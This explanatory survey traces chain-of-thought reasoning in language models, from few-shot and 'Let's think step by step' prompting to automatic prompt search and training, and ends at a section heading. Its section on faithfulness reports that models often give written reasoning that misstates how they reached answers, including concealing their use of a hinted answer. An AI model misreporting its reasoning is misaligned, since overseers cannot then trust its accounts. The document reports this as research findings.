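# Chain-of-thought reasoning in language models: from prompting to training

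## What is a chain of thought, and how does a model come to write one?

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. When given an arithmetic problem, a model can reply with only a number, or it can first write out the quantities, how they relate and the calculations. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google named the practice in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They got existing models to write these steps by putting a few worked examples before the question. AI companies later built the behaviour into the models themselves. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, both write a long chain of thought before they answer.

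A school word problem shows the difference. At Baker Middle School, 834 students, or two-thirds of the school, take music. How many students attend the school?

| Direct answer | Worked answer |
|---|---|
| 1,002 | Two-thirds of the school is 834 students. One third is 834 / 2 = 417. The whole school is 417 x 3 = 1,251. |

The direct answer is wrong, since two-thirds of 1,002 is 668. It is a real output from Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reported in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the word "Answer" at the start of the response and let the model continue. The whole response was five tokens long, tokens being the small units in which a model reads and writes text. When they supplied "Okay" instead, the same model wrote 335 tokens and got 1,251. An opening cue is a first word or two, like these,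 that steers the rest of the response.

The table shows only the arithmetic, but the layout of the steps can vary a good deal. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) presents a solution to the same problem in seven numbered steps, which include calling the total x, setting (2/3)x = 834 and multiplying both sides by 3/2.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

A token is often a word. Current models keep common words whole and break rarer ones into parts, so "highest" may become "high" and "est", according to the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Tokens can also include punctuation and line breaks. For Olmo-3-7B, a full stop followed by a blank line is a single token.

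At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Models*, describe generation as a loop: choose a token according to these probabilities, append it to the text, and go back to the start with the longer text. The probability of a whole response is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With x for the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the response,

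p(response | prompt) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". Wang and colleagues measured the first two factors for Olmo-3-7B, averaged over 100 mathematics problems. The model opened with a full stop and a blank line with probability 0.245, and after that opening it wrote "Okay" with probability 0.56. Multiplied together, they give this two-token opening a probability of about 0.14.

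Everything to the right of the bar is input, and it grows by one token at every turn of the loop. In the direct answer, the model has to get from "834" and "two-thirds" to the total within the few tokens of the answer itself. In the worked answer, the text already contains 417 and the instruction to multiply it by 3 when the model comes to write the total, and only one small multiplication remains. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable AI for mobile networks, puts this in a shorter formula, with t for the written steps and y for the final answer:

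p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) × p(y | x, t)

The model first produces the steps from the question, then produces the answer from the question and the steps together. If the model had written 427 instead of 417, that mistake would have become input for the next step. The model cannot erase what it has written, so any correction has to appear as further text. This is why many chains of thought contain remarks such as "let me double-check". When Wang and colleagues started responses with "Okay", 97% contained checking phrases, compared with 5% when they started them with "To".

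### Explanations, hidden computation and tools

People often ask a model to justify an answer it has already given. The justification can look like a chain of thought, but it comes too late to affect the answer because the model generates each token from only the tokens before it. Wei and colleagues chose the new term "chain of thought" partly for this reason, noting that explanations in earlier research usually came after the answer. When they put the steps after the answer in their prompt examples, accuracy was about the same as with no steps.

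When a model writes the steps first, its answer can depend on them, but does not necessarily do so. To produce each token, the network does a large amount of numerical computation that never appears as text, and the written steps may match that computation closely, loosely or hardly at all. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chains that form part of the computation from "post-hoc rationalisation", in which the answer is in effect fixed before the steps appear.

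*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that such mismatches are common. In one case it reviews, Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The network combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but the model described its method as the school one of adding digit by digit and carrying. It gave that description after the answer, so the case is weaker evidence about steps written beforehand. Chen and colleagues tested such steps more directly by putting an answer into the prompt as a hint. The models usually adopted the hinted answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Arcuschin and colleagues documented a different mismatch, in which the final answer is right even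 though a written step contains an error that is never corrected in the text.

Researchers disagree about how far these findings apply. Zaman and Srivastava caution that tests with hints can overstate the problem, and Barez and colleagues themselves accept that a chain of thought can be useful without recording every internal operation. A chain of thought gives some evidence of how the model reached its answer, but readers who treat it as a transcript of the computation will sometimes be misled.

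Tool use is also distinct from chain of thought. A model can write a request to run code or look something up on the web, and a program around the model, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text. If the model writes "834 / 2 = 417" unaided, that is a chain of thought, but if it sends 834 / 2 to a calculator, the 417 comes from outside. Search, in the sense of trying many solutions, also needs something beyond a single chain, such as a program that collects several responses and keeps the most common answer. Current systems combine all of these, and a long chain of thought may contain dozens of tool calls.

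### Base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models

Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The correct answer is whatever token comes next in the text, so nobody has to label it. The resulting base model continues text without any particular tendency to answer questions. After a mathematics problem, it may write a solution, but it may just as easily write another problem, since exam papers often list one problem after another. Wang and colleagues gave mathematics problems to Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, using one plain prompt, and found no answer to grade in 94% of its responses.

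Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "post-training" for everything that comes after this first stage. Three methods matter here:

- In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example responses, which it learns to reproduce. The task is still next-token prediction, but on text that the developers have selected.
- Distillation is fine-tuning on text that another model has written. The model that writes the examples is the teacher and the one that learns from them is the student.
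- In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program can confirm the answer (here, that the response ends in 1,251), the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

Reinforcement learning is attractive because, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, recognising a good output is usually easier than writing one. A checker for the school problem needs only one number, whereas fine-tuning needs somebody to write out the solution.

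An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has learned to answer requests through post-training. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. With either kind of model, the developer or operator can add a system prompt, text placed before the user's message to govern how the model responds. In the formula above, the system prompt is part of x.

### Sampling, entropy and scores

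A rollout is one complete response, including its chain of thought. Two rollouts on the same question can differ because the software normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always taking the most probable token. To adjust the randomness instead, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

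Suppose a model has written "417 x" and gives the next token "3" a probability of 0.8 and "2" a probability of 0.2. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. In bits, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the options. With two options, entropy is 0 when one is certain and 1 when they are equally likely.

| Temperature | Probability of "3" | Probability of "2" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
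| near 0 (greedy) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.92 |

Entropy can also describe whole answers. Wang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each problem in a set and computed the entropy of the final answers. If all 16 answers were 1,251, the entropy would be 0 bits, and if eight were 1,251 and eight were 1,002, it would be 1 bit. It would also be 0 bits if all 16 were 1,002, so low entropy means that the answers agree but doesn't guarantee that they are right.

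Three sets of mathematics problems recur in this research. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, with 1,319 in its test set. MATH-500 has 500 problems from a larger collection of competition mathematics. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. Researchers usually test models on the 30 problems from a given year.

Models are scored on them by pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, or by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The two can differ widely. On AIME 2024, Olmo-3-7B without a supplied opening had a pass@1 of 12.0% and a pass@16 of 51.9%. If the model had a 12% chance on every problem, sixteen independent attempts would have succeeded at least once on about 87% of the problems (1 − 0.88¹⁶). The actual figure is lower because the model solves some problems fairly often and others almost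 never. Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which of the k answers is right, which a student taking the exam could not do.

### Four ways to obtain a chain of thought

A user can get a model to write a chain of thought by putting a few solved problems, with their working, in the prompt. The model then continues in the same manner. This is called few-shot prompting. The user can also replace the examples with an instruction, the best known being "Let's think step by step". A prompt with no solved examples is called zero-shot, whether or not it includes such an instruction. Both methods change only the prompt, not the model.

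Training changes the model's probabilities, so after fine-tuning on worked solutions, or reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, a model can write out its steps even when the prompt contains only a question. Barez and colleagues attribute the behaviour to instructions, examples and reward signals.

Many models now also have a setting that turns the chain of thought on or off or limits its length. This setting depends on earlier training, and the switch itself can be very small. In Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, when thinking is off, the response begins after an empty thinking section that is already closed. When thinking is on, that section is left open for the model to fill. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B scored 87.3% on MATH-500 with thinking off and 96.8% with it on.

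## How did worked examples in the prompt bring out reasoning?

Few-shot prompting became widely known through GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI introduced in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a separate copy of a language model for each task. Brown, Mann and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that GPT-3 could often perform a task without fine-tuning when the prompt included solved examples, typically 10 to 100 of them.

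GPT-3 was weak at arithmetic. In tests, it solved all the two-digit additions, but only about a quarter of the four-digit ones and 9% of the five-digit ones. It scored 29% on two-digit multiplication. The examples in these prompts gave answers without showing the working, so the model also went straight to an answer.

### The AI Dungeon discovery

According to *NN Inner Monologue* (Gwern, 2021), users noticed in July 2020 that GPT-3 failed most multiplication problems when they asked for the answer directly. It could often solve them if the user set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Some of these users had early access to OpenAI's programming interface, and others played a version of the text adventure game AI Dungeon that ran on GPT-3. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who was experimenting with GPT-3 at the time, publicised the trick.

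Some of the original posts survive. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists screenshots from 4chan, an anonymous message board, where players got Holo the Wise Wolf to reason and Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, to do arithmetic. It also lists two posts from 17 July 2020 by a user called kleptid, who had GPT-3 check possible answers one after another. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, Robertson (2020) combined several runs of GPT-3 to add up a list recursively. Robertson called the idea unoriginal and the method slow.

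These posts show that the trick could work, but not how often it did. A screenshot of a correct sum doesn't show any failed attempts, and AI Dungeon players could retry until they got a response they liked.

The story reached a wider audience in April 2026, when Alex Reisner published "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'" in *The Atlantic*. The discovery dates from July 2020 and Google's paper from January 2022, 18 months later, but many retellings get these dates wrong. Nolan's *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did* puts the discovery in 2022 and the paper in January 2024, while AI Prompt Packs, a website about prompting, gives 2022 and 2023. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* is closer, dating the discovery to "late 2020".

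Reisner argues that the AI industry is copying the gamers' trick. The gamers do have a good claim to being the first to prompt GPT-3 this way. But researchers had been training models to write out solutions since at least 2017, and today's reasoning models depend on training as well as prompting.

### Rationales and scratchpads

In the 2017 paper *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues assembled about 100,000 algebra questions, each with five possible answers and a written explanation of the solution, called a rationale. They then trained a network from scratch to generate the rationale and the answer. It chose the correct answer 36% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

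Later researchers started from models already trained on large amounts of text. In 2021, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K with a written solution to every problem, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those solutions. This model solved 33% of the test problems. Their best system reached 55% by generating many solutions and using a second model, a verifier, to pick the most promising one.

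The layout of the steps could matter as much as the number of examples. In *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, Recchia (2021) fine-tuned a small open model, GPT-Neo, to find the remainder after a division. After training on 200 demonstrations of long division written out in full, the model passed 80% accuracy. Earlier researchers had trained a network on two million examples of the same task and got below 40%.

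Nye, Andreassen and colleagues called written intermediate steps a "scratchpad" in *Show Your Work* (2021). To add 29 and 57, their model first wrote that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 plus 5 plus the carried 1 gives 8, and finally 86. To predict a computer program's output, it first wrote out the values of the variables line by line, which worked better than predicting the output directly.

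Most of this work used fine-tuning, but as the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes, Nye and colleagues also tried scratchpads in few-shot prompts. On polynomial evaluation, a few examples with scratchpads raised accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1%. By the end of 2021, both hobbyists and researchers had prompted models to show their working, but nobody had yet tested the method across many kinds of problem and many sizes of model.

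### Eight examples with working

Wei and colleagues ran that test with eight handwritten examples to avoid the cost of fine-tuning. They reported that they had not tuned the wording.

One of the eight worked examples is about a server room that starts with nine computers and gains five more on each of four days. The working multiplies 5 by 4 to get 20, adds the original 9, and gives 29 as the answer. For comparison, the researchers used a standard few-shot prompt whose examples had answers but no working. The model used greedy decoding with both prompts. The researchers used the same eight examples for four collections of word problems. A fifth collection, drawn from the algebra questions of Ling and colleagues, is multiple choice and had four examples of its own.

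The models came from five families, including GPT-3 and two from Google, LaMDA and PaLM. The GPT-3 versions were probably instruction-tuned, unlike the base model of 2020. These are some of the results on GSM8K:

| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
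| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The largest PaLM model more than tripled its score and narrowly beat the 55% that OpenAI had reached with fine-tuning and a verifier. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, scored higher still, rising from 19.7% to 63.1%.

The gains depended heavily on the problem. On arithmetic questions that need a single operation, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% whether or not the examples in the prompt showed their working. On a set that needs several operations, showing the working raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. It also helped on some questions outside mathematics, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. On a general test of common sense, however, it raised PaLM's score by less than two points and lowered GPT-3's by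 six.

Worked examples could also help a model solve problems longer than the ones shown. In one task, the model had to join the last letter of each word in a name. All the examples used two-word names. When they showed the working, the largest PaLM model got 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names right, while standard prompting failed on both.

### Model size

Small models did slightly worse when the examples included reasoning steps. They imitated the style, producing fluent steps that did not follow from one another, and sometimes never reached an answer. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method improves performance only at around 100 billion parameters. Their results are less clear-cut, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score on GSM8K.

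To see how greater size helped, researchers examined 45 mistakes made by the 62-billion-parameter model. It had misunderstood the question in 20, left out a step in 18, and made other errors in the remaining seven. When asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, it multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest model first converted the length to 48 inches and got 8. The largest model corrected a substantial share of each kind of mistake, but size may not be the only reason, because bigger models had often also had more training.

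This size threshold no longer holds. Olmo-3-7B has only seven billion parameters, but it solved the Baker Middle School problem once it had "Okay" as an opening cue. The apparent minimum size in 2022 seems to have depended a good deal on how developers trained models at the time.

### Ruling out other explanations

Compared with a standard prompt, a prompt with working gets the model to write an equation, makes its response longer, and may help it recall useful knowledge. Wei and colleagues changed what the examples contained to test separately whether each of these differences explained the improvement. The table gives the results for the largest LaMDA model on GSM8K, MAWPS (a second set of word problems), and the last-letter task.

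| What the examples contained | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% | not applicable |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% | 7.2% |
| Answer, then working | 6.1% | 43.6% | 0.0% |
| Working, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% | 77.5% |

Equations alone helped on MAWPS, where many problems take only one or two steps, but not on GSM8K. So the benefit on harder problems can't come just from having an equation to evaluate. The model also has to turn the wording of the question into the right equation, and it went wrong at that step. In one problem, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of table tennis and 25% more in the next 20. With equations only, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, confusing minutes with points, and answered 6. (The expression equals 9, which happens to be the right total.) When it wrote out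 the steps, it found that 25% more than 4 is 5, and added the two scores to get 9.

In the version with dots, the model wrote one dot for each character of the equation needed to solve the problem. The dots gave it extra tokens, and therefore extra computation, but contained no reasoning. Accuracy stayed at about the level of standard prompting, so a longer response did not improve accuracy much by itself, at least for a model not trained to use such filler.

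Examples that put the working after the answer brought no real gain. This is evidence against the idea that worked examples help only by activating relevant knowledge in the model, because the prompt still contained all the working and should have activated that knowledge in either order.

The exact wording of the examples mattered less. Two other members of the team wrote their own working for the same eight questions, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with their versions. With examples taken from GSM8K itself, which had solutions by crowd workers, it scored between 12.6% and 12.7%. Some tasks were more sensitive to how the examples were written. When the researchers tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them could not write examples that worked, but a third wrote a set that let the model solve the task perfectly.

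### Self-consistency: sampling many chains and voting

Greedy decoding produces one chain of thought, and one mistake in it can make the answer wrong. To reduce this risk, Xuezhi Wang, Jason Wei and colleagues kept the worked examples in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) but sampled many chains at a temperature above zero, discarded the reasoning and chose the most common final answer.

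Suppose a model attempts the Baker Middle School problem five times:

| Attempt | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 834 / 2 = 417, then 417 x 3 | 1,251 |
| 2 | 834 x 2/3 | 556 |
| 3 | 834 x 3/2 | 1,251 |
| 4 | 834 x 2 | 1,668 |
| 5 | 834 / 2 = 417, then 834 + 417 | 1,251 |

The answer 1,251 wins with three votes, even though the model reached it by three different routes. It would also have won with only two votes, as long as the other three attempts had all given different answers. In symbols, if aᵢ is the answer at the end of chain i, the method chooses

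â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) counts as 1 if chain i ends in answer a and as 0 otherwise. This estimates which answer is most probable once every possible chain has been taken into account:

p(y | x) = Σₜ p(t | x) × p(y | x, t)

There are far too many possible chains t to add up directly, so the sampled ones stand in for the rest.

Voting helps when wrong answers are scattered and hurts when the model usually makes the same mistake. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right and all the wrong attempts agree, a vote among five independent attempts is right about 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the vote is right only about 32% of the time.

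With 40 sampled chains per problem, the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, but this required generating 40 times as many responses. Unlike pass@k, this score doesn't depend on anyone recognising the right answer among the candidates. The method does need answers that a program can match with one another, which is much harder for essays than for numbers.

### Examples with invalid steps

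There was already some reason to doubt that bad reasoning in the examples would ruin the results, as it should if models learned how to reason from them. Min, Lyu and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that giving few-shot examples random labels barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification tasks.

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023), Boshi Wang, Sewon Min and colleagues rewrote the working in chain-of-thought examples so that its steps were invalid. For instance, the working in the server-room example could subtract the 4 days from the 9 computers to get 5, multiply by the 5 computers a day to get 25, and add the 4 days to reach 29. The numbers come from the question and the answer is right, but the steps make no sense. Prompts with invalid steps kept more than 80 to 90% of the performance of ordinary chain-of-thought prompts,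 depending on the measure, and the models still wrote coherent working.

Accuracy fell much more when the steps were irrelevant to the question or out of order than when they were logically invalid. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues similarly found in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) that logically invalid examples gave nearly the same gains as valid ones on a varied set of difficult tasks.

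The examples therefore mostly show the model what kind of text to write, which is text that starts from the quantities in the question, works towards the answer in order, and states it at the end. The ability to make each step correctly has to come largely from earlier training, which fits with the failure of small models given the same examples. Valid steps still helped somewhat in Boshi Wang and colleagues' experiments, so the content of the examples mattered to some degree. But if the examples mainly prompt a way of writing that the model has already learned, something much shorter might work. Within months of the chain-of-thought paper, researchers had replaced the examples with a single sentence.

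## What did "Let's think step by step" change?

Almost a year before the chain-of-thought paper, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) argued that a prompt often needs no examples. Its main example was translation. A few pairs of French and English sentences can't teach a model French, so if they help GPT-3 translate, they must do so mostly by showing it which of its existing abilities to use. A clear enough prompt without examples should then work just as well.

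Reynolds and McDonell tested this on two versions of GPT-3, scoring the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. With ten examples in the format of the original GPT-3 paper, the larger version scored 27.9. With no examples, only the labels "French:" and "English:", it scored 33.3. Adding one example to that simpler prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because GPT-3 treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one story. These results come from a single task, though, and OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 using 64 examples, which was more examples than they could test.

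Reynolds and McDonell also applied the idea to reasoning, following the question with "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" so that GPT-3 would write out its working before answering. Earlier users had guided GPT-3 through a problem one step at a time, but Reynolds and McDonell didn't have to intervene along the way. The results were mixed. Given f(x) = x × x and asked for f(f(3)), GPT-3 wrote out some steps but reached 27 instead of 81. They published a few outputs like this one and did not score the phrase on a benchmark.

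### One sentence and two prompts

Kojima, Gu and colleagues ran that test in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), four months after the chain-of-thought paper. They used the sentence "Let's think step by step" unchanged on 12 sets of questions. Their main model was text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.

Worked examples have a practical advantage that is easy to overlook. They all end the same way, with words such as "The answer is 29", and the model copies that ending. Without them, a scoring program can't easily tell which number in the working is the answer. Kojima and colleagues therefore prompted the model twice for each question. On the Baker Middle School problem, their method would go like this:

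| Stage | What the prompt contains | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasoning | The question, then "Let's think step by step." | Two-thirds of the school is 834 students. One third is 834 / 2 = 417. The whole school is 417 x 3 = 1,251. |
| 2. Answer | Everything from stage 1, then "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" | 1,251 |

The two stages correspond to the two factors in p(t | x) × p(y | x, t), if the added phrases count as part of the prompt. The model used greedy decoding in both stages. A short program then took the first number from the second response, so "probably 375 and 376" would count as 375. For multiple-choice questions, the second prompt ended with "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and the program took the first capital letter.

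### Where the sentence helped

These are some of the results for text-davinci-002. In the middle column, the model had to answer immediately.

| Test | Direct answer | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic with several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 31.3% | 52.4% |
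| Working out dates | 49.3% | 67.5% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| AddSub (simple addition and subtraction) | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

As with worked examples, the gains were large where a problem takes several steps and small or negative where it takes one.

The apparent gain on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, was an artefact of the cue used to get a direct answer. Accuracy seemed to rise from 12.7% to 54.8% with "Let's think step by step". But guessing would get about half of the questions right, so 12.7% suggests that most of the direct responses contained no usable answer. When the researchers changed the cue from "The answer (Yes or No) is" to "The answer is", the direct score rose to 54.3% and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. The same change raised the direct score on a coin-flipping task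 from 12.8% to 53.8%, but the model still did far better on that task with "Let's think step by step", at around 90%.

Eight worked examples still worked better than the sentence, scoring 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. But with only two examples, the model scored 41.3% on GSM8K, hardly more than the 40.7% it scored with the sentence alone. Putting the sentence at the start of the working in each of the eight examples raised the GSM8K score to 51.5% but made no real difference on MultiArith. The pattern was similar for the largest PaLM model, which scored 43.0% on GSM8K with the sentence and 56.9% with worked examples. Sampling 40 chains of thought and taking the most common answer raised those scores to 70.1% and 74.4%, which narrowed the gap.

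Worked examples also have to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues gave the model examples from CommonsenseQA and then asked it MultiArith questions, it scored 27.0%, compared with 78.7% when they used "Let's think step by step" and no examples. The main practical advantage of the new method was that nobody had to write new examples for each kind of problem.

The sentence did little for small models. PaLM went from 2.1% to 2.4% on GSM8K at 8 billion parameters and from 7.0% to 10.5% at 62 billion. GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, responded to one question by listing "Step 1" through "Step 25" with nothing written beside them. Training mattered too. The original GPT-3, a base model, improved from 3.3% to 19.0% on MultiArith, much less than text-davinci-002 did. OpenAI had not published details of the newer model's training data, so it is hard to say how much of its step-by-step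 ability came from instruction tuning.

### What went wrong in the reasoning

On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 got about 128 of the 600 problems wrong when prompted with "Let's think step by step" and 42 wrong when given eight worked examples. Kojima and colleagues read a sample of 50 errors from the first method and all 42 from the second. Calculation slips made up 8% of the errors with the sentence and 26% of those with examples. Scaled up to all the errors, that is roughly ten slips for each method, so the model probably calculated about equally well either way.

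Most of the extra errors were of other kinds. Sometimes the model reached the right answer and then kept going. In one problem, 15 people, eight of them children, go to a restaurant where children eat free and an adult meal costs $5. The model worked out that seven adults would pay $35, then added the eight children and answered 43. At other times, it just restated the question or hit the 128-token limit before finishing. Unlike a worked example, "Let's think step by step" doesn't show the model how to get started or when to stop.

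Common-sense questions caused a different problem. Asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model wrote a sensible paragraph about exercise, diet and sleep, then chose options B, C and D. The scoring program took B, which happened to be correct. Of 50 correct CommonsenseQA answers the researchers checked, 22% followed faulty reasoning, often because the model failed to settle on one option.

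### How much the wording mattered

Kojima and colleagues also tried 15 other phrases on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. The table gives a selection.

| Type | Phrase at the start of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages reasoning | Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| | First, | 77.3% |
| | Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| | Let's think | 57.5% |
| | The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
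| Misleading | Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| | Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| | By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |
| Irrelevant | Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| | It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |
| None | | 17.7% |

All the phrases that encouraged reasoning helped, including the one that Reynolds and McDonell had proposed, but their accuracy differed by as much as 33 points. "First," did almost as well as the best sentence. It works as an opening cue, much as "Okay" did for Olmo-3-7B. The irrelevant phrases left accuracy slightly below that of a direct answer, so putting just any text before the answer was not enough.

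This comparison used one model and one set of fairly easy problems. It left open whether a better phrase existed and whether the best phrase for text-davinci-002 would also be best for other models.

### Searching for a better phrase by machine

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, automated the search with a method called Automatic Prompt Engineer. They first collected reasoning that text-davinci-002 had written after "Let's think step by step" and threw out every case with a wrong answer. A language model then proposed other phrases beginning with "Let's", and the program kept the one that made the remaining correct reasoning most probable. With r for a candidate phrase, x for a question and t for its correct reasoning, it looked for

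r̂ = argmaxᵣ Σ log p(t | x, r)

where the sum runs over the collected questions. The winner began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and added that this was to be sure of the right answer. With this phrase, text-davinci-002 scored 82.0% on MultiArith, up from 78.7%, and 43.0% on GSM8K, up from 40.7%. These are small gains, equal to about 20 and 30 more problems solved, and some of the difference may be chance. The new phrase improved results on only six of the 12 sets of questions that Kojima and colleagues had used.

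A search of this kind finds instructions that score well, which may not do what its designers wanted. When Zhou and colleagues used it to find an instruction for a rhyming task, one of the top results was a request for a function that capitalises the first letter of a word. It scored 100% because the model returned the same word, and every word rhymes with itself.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO, a method in which a model writes new phrases based on how earlier ones scored. The model reads up to 20 previous phrases with their scores, ordered from worst to best, along with three sample problems, and writes a new phrase meant to score higher. It does this eight times per round. A second model tries each new phrase on about 260 GSM8K training problems, and the new phrases are added to the list with their scores.

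The search used Google's PaLM 2-L to solve the problems and started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training problems. The score rose to 71.3% in round 4 with "Let's break it down!" and to 78.2% in round 6 with "Let's do the math!". Round 107 produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on the full GSM8K test set.

The mention of a deep breath probably had little to do with this. Another search, with a different model writing the phrases, found "Break this down.", which scored 79.9%, a difference of about four problems out of 1,319. Small changes in wording had large effects, even between phrases that a reader would take to mean much the same. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines them, scored only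 49.4%. The model's responses may have depended more on the kind of text that tends to follow such phrases in its training data than on their meaning.

GSM8K scores from the three papers show how far the results carried over between models. PaLM 2-L was a base model, and text-bison was an instruction-tuned model from the same family. A dash means the papers give no score.

| Phrase | text-davinci-002 | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
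|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 34.0% | 56.8% |
| Let's solve the problem. | – | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| Let's think step by step. | 40.7% | 71.8% | 64.4% |
| Let's work this out in a step by step way … | 43.0% | 58.8% | 65.6% |
| Take a deep breath … | – | 80.2% | – |
| Let's work through this problem step-by-step: | – | – | 68.5% |

The phrase from Automatic Prompt Engineer beat "Let's think step by step" on text-davinci-002 and, by about one point, on text-bison. On PaLM 2-L, it was 13 points worse, and even "Let's solve the problem" did better. Some of the difference between PaLM 2-L and text-bison may come from placement, because the phrase came at the start of the answer for PaLM 2-L but before or after the question for text-bison.

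Wording mattered much less for text-bison. The best phrase added 12 points to its score, compared with 46 for PaLM 2-L. This is probably because an instruction-tuned model often writes some working without being asked. Reasoning models do this by design, so a phrase like this has less to add.

A good phrase could also work on new problems for the same model. "Take a deep breath" also beat "Let's think step by step" for PaLM 2-L on MultiArith, by 95.3% to 85.7%, and on the algebra questions of Ling and colleagues, by 54.3% to 44.9%. Instructions transferred less well between models. On other language tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply when they used instructions found for text-davinci-002 with the original GPT-3, and vice versa.

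The search also depends on the model that runs it. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tried the method with Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and reported limitations when small models write the phrases. Researchers are still developing automatic prompt search, as in *APEX* (2026), but these results show no sign of one best sentence for every model. The most successful phrases don't all contain the words "step by step", and none of them explains how to solve a problem, so the improvement had to come from the text that the model wrote next.

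## Why does writing out the steps improve the answer?

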